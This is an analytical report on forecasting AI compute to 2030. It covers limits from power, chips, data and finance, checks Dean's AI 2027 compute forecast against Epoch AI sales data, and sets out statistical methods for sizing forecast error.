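| Constraint | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
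| Power across the United States | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the minimum time a training run needs for steps that must happen one after another, including communication between chips. Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first limit reached, followed by chips.

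Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

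To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that American data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to about 90. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, which would be enough.

Companies have found electricity for AI faster than Epoch AI's central case projected. In that case, American AI capacity grows 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. By then chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 72% of which went to the United States. The American share would need between 12 and 21 gigawatts, at 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for GB200s and 1.45 for H100s. Even if a third of those chips were still waiting for a building or a power connection, the central case was too low. If the power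 record for a single campus keeps doubling every ten months, a campus will pass 5 gigawatts, the top of the study's range, in 2028.

The chip estimate has also held up. Epoch AI expected the number of GPU dies to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and the number Nvidia sold rose 80% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one lab could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. If sales keep growing at the current rate, the world total will pass 100 million in 2027.

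Training sets are still far smaller than the supply of text. The largest known training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Beam and Nemotron 3 Ultra, two large models of 2026, used 24 trillion and 20 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. Using all of it would allow 30 times as much data as in 2024 and a model 30 times as large, which would take 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP the trend requires, so developers would also need images, video or AI-written text.

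It is hard to tell whether training runs are still on the trend. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4, released that month. The same trend gives 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for December 2026, seven times the largest known run, but the chips for a run that size exist, and a lab could have done one without disclosing it.

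### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* describes very rapid AI progress up to the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how much compute the world would have by then. He started with manufacturing:

H100-equivalents produced = chip area produced × performance per unit of area

For 2026, Dean expected factories to produce as much chip area as 16 million H100s, with 1.64 times the H100's performance per unit of area. That gives about 26 million H100-equivalents, which he rounds to 25 million. He expected performance per area to grow 1.35-fold a year and area 1.65-fold, so the world's stock would grow about 2.25-fold.

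Dean derived the 1.65 figure from two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory on a shared base. Dean expected the capacity for both to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer products are harder to make. Silicon wafers were plentiful, since AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023.

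The table compares his forecast with Epoch AI's sales estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last row is based on the assumption that sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those in 2025.

| Year | Production, Dean | Sales, Epoch AI | Stock, Dean | Stock, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | 13.3 | 18 | 20.2 |
| 2026 | 25 | about 33 | 40 | about 54 |

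Dean's forecasts for 2025 were 17% too low for production and 11% too low for the stock. The stock forecast was closer partly by luck, because his growth rate was too low but his starting point for 2023 was more than twice Epoch AI's, which leaves out chips sold before 2022, and this partly made up the difference. Dean also weights chips by the bit-weighted speed used in export rules, which gives the B300 more credit than Epoch AI's 8-bit measure does. In his unit, actual production would be even further above his forecast.

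The gap appears to have widened in newer data. Chip makers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, and Epoch AI found that capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year or so. That makes about 42 million by autumn 2026, more than Dean expected for the end of that year.

Dean's forecast for individual chips was less accurate than his forecast of the world total. He expected Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 with 16-bit numbers. It is four times as fast, though nearly nine times as fast with 8-bit numbers. Rubin had little effect on the totals above, because Nvidia recorded no sales of it before August 2026.

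Dean's financial forecasts were good. He expected the leading AI company to earn $45 billion in 2026 and spend $40 billion on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and its compute spending reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. He also expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

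The scenario's forecasts of individual training run sizes are more doubtful. In the scenario, the leading company finishes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026, both larger than any known run. Dean assumed that 40% of a leading company's compute goes to training runs, but OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research compute budget on final training runs in 2024. Dean called this part of the forecast a best guess but considered the production figures informed.

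Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) shows an estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents, based on only three people's forecasts, while Dean's figure for the same date is 100 million. Quarterly sales were probably close to 10 million by autumn 2026, so the stock would reach about 90 million by January 2028 even if sales stopped growing. The Metaculus estimate could now be correct only if chip sales fell steeply or the question were resolved using a narrower count.

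### Packaging, memory and power

Chip buyers still want more than manufacturers can deliver, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026. So for now, production limits available compute more than demand does.

TSMC more than doubled capacity for its main form of advanced packaging during 2024, from about 14,500 wafers a month to about 34,000, and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. But larger packages use up part of the new capacity. A Blackwell or Rubin GPU has two large dies and more memory stacks than an H100, so a packaging line that handles twice as much silicon doesn't produce twice as many GPUs. Larger packages are also harder to make, as Nvidia apparently found with the four-die design it abandoned.

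Memory may be the tighter limit. Three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, which HBM is made of. The investment bank Jefferies thinks tight supply has given these companies unprecedented power over prices (New Kerala, *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026). They can move production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, as they did in 2024, but this raises prices for phones and computers and can't continue forever.

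A memory shortage limits the number of GPUs more than it limits their combined speed. The B300 and Rubin both carry 288 gigabytes of memory, but Rubin is 3.9 times as fast in 8-bit work. If memory production stayed flat and Nvidia switched completely from the B300 to Rubin, the combined 8-bit speed of the GPUs it sold each year would almost quadruple. Capacity for long agent sessions would grow much less, because it depends on how many users' caches fit in memory.

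Electric power has affected where companies build more than how much they build. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic is using five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts for one large deployment. Four of the five have different lead developers, who already had permitted land and a large grid connection. Using all of them at once is faster than waiting for one company to prepare a single 1.4-gigawatt site.

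A company can also build its own power supply. The 2024 study's forecast was that new gas or solar plants would take three to five years to build, and that the power infrastructure for a large training run would cost about 40% as much as its GPUs. The need for power would then make compute more expensive and delay it, but would not set an absolute limit.

Wafers could become the next constraint. Dean expected AI chips to take up to 40% of TSMC's advanced production by 2027, after which growth in chip area would slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With his 1.35-fold yearly improvement in performance per area, production of computing power would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Anyone extending today's 2.5-fold growth to 2030 has to assume TSMC and its competitors will build factories much faster than they have so far.

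### Capital spending and cash flow

Epoch AI compared the capital spending of the five largest owners of AI compute (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) with their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

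The date varies widely by company. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was just reaching it, but Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

Extending the trend in spending gave more accurate predictions than Wall Street's forecasts. The Next Web reports that analysts raised their forecast of 2026 AI capital spending by about half between January and July, from about $485 billion to about $730 billion. Bogaart and colleagues noted in June that the large cloud companies' spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection.

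These companies remain profitable because they spread the cost of a data center over several years in their accounts. But they now need outside money to keep increasing their spending. They had raised $255 billion in shares and debt by June 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They also use large leases, which FactSet (2026) counts among their main new sources of finance. A lease adds compute with little upfront cash, so cash spending understates how much a company has committed to pay.

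AI labs depend even more on outside money. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for this plan. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The company will repay the lenders from Anthropic's lease payments. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

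Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The rates differ partly because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. The five data centers have another $15.2 billion of debt, which Google partly guarantees.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. The Information reports the view that capital has become the main bottleneck, in connection with a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These views can both be true, because those cloud companies are much smaller than Google or Broadcom and lenders have more reason to worry about them.

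The evidence from Anthropic is also weaker for later years. Its debt is about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would take about $900 billion at the same cost. If Broadcom backed the same share of the chip debt, its guarantees would grow to around $600 billion. Such guarantees would protect lenders least in a general AI slump, because Broadcom's income would fall too.

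When Axios reported on the fundraising in June, its scale had already led to worries about an AI bubble and about whether the investments would pay off. If such doubts lowered share prices, raising money by selling shares would become more expensive. A company whose shares had fallen by a quarter would have to issue a third more of them to raise the same amount. But the effect on chip sales would be delayed, because companies order chips and sign construction contracts well in advance.

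### Is there a lasting shortage?

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI also used its model of text generation to compare the world's supply of tokens with demand. It assumed that all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, ran the open model Kimi K2.6. These chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

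To estimate how high demand could go, Epoch AI started with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% of whom used AI every day in 2025. AI use at Meta averaged about a million output tokens per employee per day, while some Apple engineers had an allowance that would buy about 25 million a day at Kimi's prices. If all the daily users matched the Meta rate, they would need about 200 million tokens a second; at the Apple rate, they would need about 4 billion. With the longest inputs, supply would be about 2.5 times demand at the Meta rate and an eighth of demand at the Apple rate.

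The growth rates point towards a shortage. The number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has the estimated total for all providers, while Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. The ratio of demand to supply would therefore rise 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, a 2.5-fold surplus would disappear in ten months and a 30-fold surplus in about three years. Epoch AI later found that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If supply grew at that rate, the 2.5-fold surplus would last about fourteen months.

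Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, so they risk turning users away or paying for idle chips. Flat monthly subscriptions make planning harder, because someone who uses ten times as much AI costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how providers respond by limiting usage and sending simple questions to smaller models.

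One argument against a lasting shortage is that the token counts combine large and small models. If much of the growth in tokens came from short search summaries written by small models, demand for compute grew much less than tenfold. Prices also fell during this period (GPT-4o cost between a quarter and a sixth as much as GPT-4 at launch), which encouraged people to use more tokens. Rising prices would discourage use.

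Models are also getting more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A task that needs a scarce, expensive model today may run on a small one next year. Epoch AI therefore expects the largest models to be used for work valuable enough to justify their price, such as programming, while everyday users keep getting better service from smaller models.

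This argument is convincing for any fixed task, but much less so for the best models. Efficiency gains make new uses affordable, and agents that work for hours can use almost any amount of compute. A persistent shortage of the best models, with high prices and usage limits, can coexist with cheap and plentiful AI for ordinary questions. The high prices also give chip makers and cloud companies a reason to expand the supply of compute.

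### Why spending matters more than chip design

Bigger budgets contributed more than faster chips to the growth in compute. The speed of the leading supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so speed per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 70% of the growth. Hardware cost grew faster than the number of chips, which rose 1.6-fold a year, because each new generation cost more per chip.

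The figures for the whole industry are similar. Capital spending grew 70% a year, and most estimates of annual growth in performance per dollar are between 30% and 49%. Multiplying the two growth rates implies that new compute grew 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI found in chip sales. Spending accounts for 57% to 67% of that growth.

The table shows what would happen by 2030 if either trend slowed. It starts from 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 and a stock of 54 million, and does not subtract retired chips.

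| Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Sold in 2030 (millions) | Stock at end of 2030 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 40% a year | 1,060 | 1,820 |
| 70% | none | 280 | 640 |
| 23%, as fast as cash flow | 40% | 290 | 670 |
| none | 40% | 130 | 380 |

If spending grew only as fast as cash flow, the effect on the stock of compute would be about as large as if chips stopped improving. If spending stopped growing, the stock in 2030 would be about a fifth of what current trends give. It would still be seven times as large as in 2026, because companies would keep buying chips, and better ones each year.

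The top row is also the least likely. If capital spending grew 70% a year from $730 billion in 2026, it would reach about $6.1 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of today's American GDP. AI would have to earn enormous revenues to justify that spending. Chip design faces no comparable limit before 2030, since even pessimistic estimates of the energy limit leave room for several years of progress.

Spending can also change faster than chip performance. A new chip takes years to design, so the designs for 2027 and 2028 are already well advanced and their performance is fairly predictable. A few companies can cut their orders within a year if lenders or shareholders lose confidence. If chip makers responded to weaker demand by charging 20% less, each dollar would buy 25% more compute, which would partly offset the cuts. But this would happen only once, while slower growth in spending would reduce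 the forecast further every year.

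## How wide the error on a forecast should be

Studies of growth often give an interval for the growth rate, which readers can easily mistake for the likely error of a forecast. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), for example, gives a 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. This is the uncertainty in the average growth rate since 2022, as estimated from Epoch AI's sales data, not a range for next year's growth. The rate since 2024, 2.5-fold a year, falls below the interval.

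An interval can also leave out much of the uncertainty in the rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues' interval for 16-bit speed is about eight percentage points wide, but they cite studies with rates 26 to 37 points lower. The choice of method therefore matters far more than the scatter of chips around the line. *The structure of technological learning* reports a similar problem in forecasts for water electrolysis, where defensible models gave very different costs from the same learning rate.

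The error range on a forecast also has to allow for whatever happens between now and the forecast date. Researchers have estimated the size of that error by making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened next.

### Testing simple laws on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and aluminium. They then used hindcasting, which means choosing a past year, fitting a formula only to the data up to that year, and forecasting the cost in each later year. They repeated this for every possible starting year.

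Two of the six formulas they compared are well known. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. The other formulas were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a law based on yearly production, and two combinations of these laws.

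Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster gains little from choosing the best law.

Errors also grew the further ahead the forecast was. Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Their expected error was a factor of two either way for 2020 and about five for 2030.

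The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cost is proportional to (cumulative production)^(−w), and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. For transistors, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a w of 0.849 and a g of 0.582, so costs should fall at a logarithmic rate of 0.494 a year. This is close to the measured rate of 0.498, a fall of about 39% a year.

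For AI chips, the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law would matter if sales slowed. Performance per dollar would keep improving at the same rate under Moore's law, but more slowly under Wright's. Past data don't show which is right, because production rarely fell in Nagy and colleagues' sample. Falling prices may also cause production to grow, since people buy more when prices are lower.

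Wartime production is a better test, because governments order weapons for military reasons, not because they have become cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of Second World War military products in which experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. If the same were true of chips, annual growth of 40% in performance per dollar would fall towards 18% as cumulative production levelled off.

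### A formula for the error

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models progress as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate because each year starts from where the last one ended, whereas with an ordinary trend line, the next value is expected to return to the line after a bad year.

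The size of the forecast error follows in three steps:

1. Call the standard deviation of the yearly shocks K. Over t years, t independent shocks add up to a variance of tK².
2. The forecaster doesn't know the true drift and uses the average of the last m yearly changes, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies this error by t, so its variance becomes t²K²/m.
3. Future shocks are independent of past ones, so the two variances add:

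variance of the log forecast = K² (t + t²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back. More frequent data don't reduce the second term, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last values. Twelve quarters of chip sales therefore estimate the drift no better than three years of annual figures, although the quarterly figures help to measure K.

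Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good years tend to follow good years, so they added a correlation between successive shocks and set its strength at 0.63 to match the observed errors. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, so the higher value may be making up for something else the model leaves out.

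Their sample also made forecasting somewhat easier. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop.

### Three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year

Suppose AI chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown 2.5-fold a year for five years, with K = 0.25. This means that growth in a typical year is about 28% above or 22% below the average. The central forecast for three years ahead is 2.5³, or about 16-fold growth. Its error is:

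variance = 0.25² × (3 + 3²/5) = 0.30

standard deviation = √0.30 ≈ 0.55

90% range = 15.6 × e^(±1.645 × 0.55) ≈ 6 to 38

The 90% interval for the growth rate alone would be 2.1 to 3.0, which compounds to a range of only 9 to 27.

The value of K is illustrative but realistic. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly noise in production was 0.16 for transistors, 0.25 for DRAM memory chips, 0.31 for hard disks and 0.82 for laser diodes. The range would be 9 to 28 with the transistor figure and 5 to 47 with the hard disk figure. The laser diode figure would make a three-year forecast almost worthless.

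Five years of data are too few to measure K well. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails. The table shows the effect of this correction and of their correlation between successive shocks:

| Years ahead | Central growth | Simple formula | With Student's t | With Student's t and correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
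| 1 | 2.5-fold | 1.6 to 3.9 | 1.4 to 4.5 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| 3 | 16-fold | 6 to 38 | 5 to 50 | 4 to 66 |
| 5 | 98-fold | 27 to 360 | 18 to 530 | 11 to 840 |

The last column is approximate because the formula for correlated shocks is less accurate with so little data. Even so, the simple formula probably gives too narrow a range beyond the first year. Epoch AI's rate of 2.5 is based on less than three years of data, not five. With only three yearly changes, the expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's model is infinite, so the data on AI chips can't determine the range without evidence from other technologies.

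### Later tests

Lafond and colleagues applied the random-walk approach to Wright's law with 51 technologies and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's law. They gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that forecasters knew future production. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add to the error.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test closer to AI chips. Researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual values fell within the prediction intervals. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because it covered only four years of one very steady trend.

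In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared older forecasts of energy costs, made by experts and by models, with the actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts', and the models' ranges contained the actual costs more often. For 2030, the experts mostly gave narrower ranges than the models.

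Both groups underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because, as Meng and colleagues suggest, policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. Forecasts of AI compute have also tended to be too low. When a common cause affects many technologies, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error.

### Combining errors in the chain

Usable compute is a product of several terms, so its logarithm is a sum. If the errors are independent, their variances add. Suppose a forecaster knows the number of chips to within a factor of 2 and utilisation to within a factor of 1.5, both with 90% confidence. The combined factor is

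e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 2.2

Multiplying the two factors would give 3, which is too wide, because both terms are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

That changes if the errors have a common cause. For two terms with standard deviations a and b and correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

a² + b² + 2ρab

Suppose the number of chips bought and the share of them that have a powered building to run in are each uncertain by a factor of 2. If the two errors are independent, the number of running chips is uncertain by a factor of 2.7. But the errors can be correlated, since a finance shock would cut both chip orders and construction. The factor rises to 3.3 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 4 with perfect correlation.

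Some correlations make the range narrower. Faster chips often have lower utilisation, as Beam's did compared with Llama 3.1's, so treating peak speed and utilisation as independent would make the range for their product too wide.

### The largest sources of error

The table applies this method to the largest training run at one leading lab, with the length of the run fixed. Each factor gives the distance from the centre of the range to either end. The growth factors come from the simple formula, and the rest come from published estimates and reports.

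| Source of error | Evidence | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab's compute given to the run | 5% (from OpenAI's spending) to 40% (Dean's assumption) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Utilisation over the whole run | 13% (Beam) to about 40% (Llama 3.1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Growth in the lab's compute | Formula with K = 0.25 and m = 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| The lab's compute today | Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic | 1.4 | 1.4 |
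| Number format | Rubin equals 4 H100s in 16-bit work, 8.8 in 8-bit | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| All combined, if independent | | 3.8 | 6.3 |

(The one-year factor for number format assumes that half of the lab's computing power comes from Rubin GPUs.)

In a one-year forecast, the share of compute given to the run accounts for about 60% of the error variance, and utilisation is the second-largest source. Better counts of the world's chips would therefore hardly improve the forecast, but a lab's own staff could forecast much more accurately because they know how the lab plans to use its chips.

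Over five years, growth becomes the largest source of variance, at about half, and the share given to the run drops to second. For the world's total compute, growth is the largest source at both horizons, because the total doesn't depend on how a lab uses its chips.

These factors are rough. The utilisation range comes from only two runs, and the range for the share combines an estimate based on spending with an assumption that may cover more than one final run. Nobody has tested the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) on thousands of past cases, as Farmer and Lafond did with theirs.

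The growth factor agrees with a published range. Epoch AI's 2024 range for the number of chips one developer could have by 2030 extends a factor of 4.5 either side of its centre, and the formula also gives 4.5 for six years. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI based its range on estimates of chip production and of one developer's share.

The combined factors could also be too small because growth and the share given to the run may be correlated. A lab short of money might buy fewer chips and also devote a larger share of them to paying customers, leaving fewer for training. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the five-year factor from 6.3 to 8.8.

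### What a formula fitted to past data misses

Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied had sudden changes in trend, so the errors they measured partly reflect such changes. But they tested forecasts of costs, and they suspect that production departs from exponential growth more often. AI chip sales have already departed from it. Extrapolating Epoch AI's roughly sixfold growth rate for 2023 over the next two years, with K = 0.25 and m = 5, would have given 36-fold growth with a 90% range of 18 to 72. Actual growth was 2.5-fold a year, or about sixfold over the two years.

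The formula also has no upper limit. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If performance per dollar grows 40% a year, a 98-fold rise in sales over five years would take about 18 times as much spending, or $18 trillion a year, which is more than half of current US GDP. The central five-year forecast is therefore implausibly high, and widening the range around it would not correct that.

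One alternative is to fit an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead and even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level. But all 120 technologies had already matured, while AI chip sales may be at any point on their curve. Forecasts for technologies that are still growing are very uncertain. For solar power in 2050, for example, the 90% range is 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year.

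Export rules can change abruptly, and the effect on a forecast depends on whose compute it covers. When the US decided to allow sales of the H200, for instance, the best Nvidia chip that countries under export controls could buy became 6.7 times as fast by the measure used in the rules. For a Chinese developer, that change is bigger than most of the errors in the table. But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so the decision affects the world total much less.

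A war in Taiwan could affect everyone's supply, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips there. If chip production stopped throughout 2027, the stock would stay at about 54 million H100-equivalents instead of reaching the 137 million that current growth implies. A 90% range leaves only a 5% chance that the result falls below its lower end. If a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of a war that stops production before the forecast date, that risk uses up the whole 5%. The lower end then has to be set lower, so that the total chance of falling below it is still 5% once ordinary shortfalls are included.

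AI-assisted chip design could instead push compute above the forecast. It would have little effect within a year, because the next chips' designs are already well advanced. But if it doubled the yearly growth in performance per dollar from 40% to 80% for the last three years of a five-year forecast, the same spending would buy 2.1 times as much compute at the end. Total compute would be higher still if better chips also attracted more investment.
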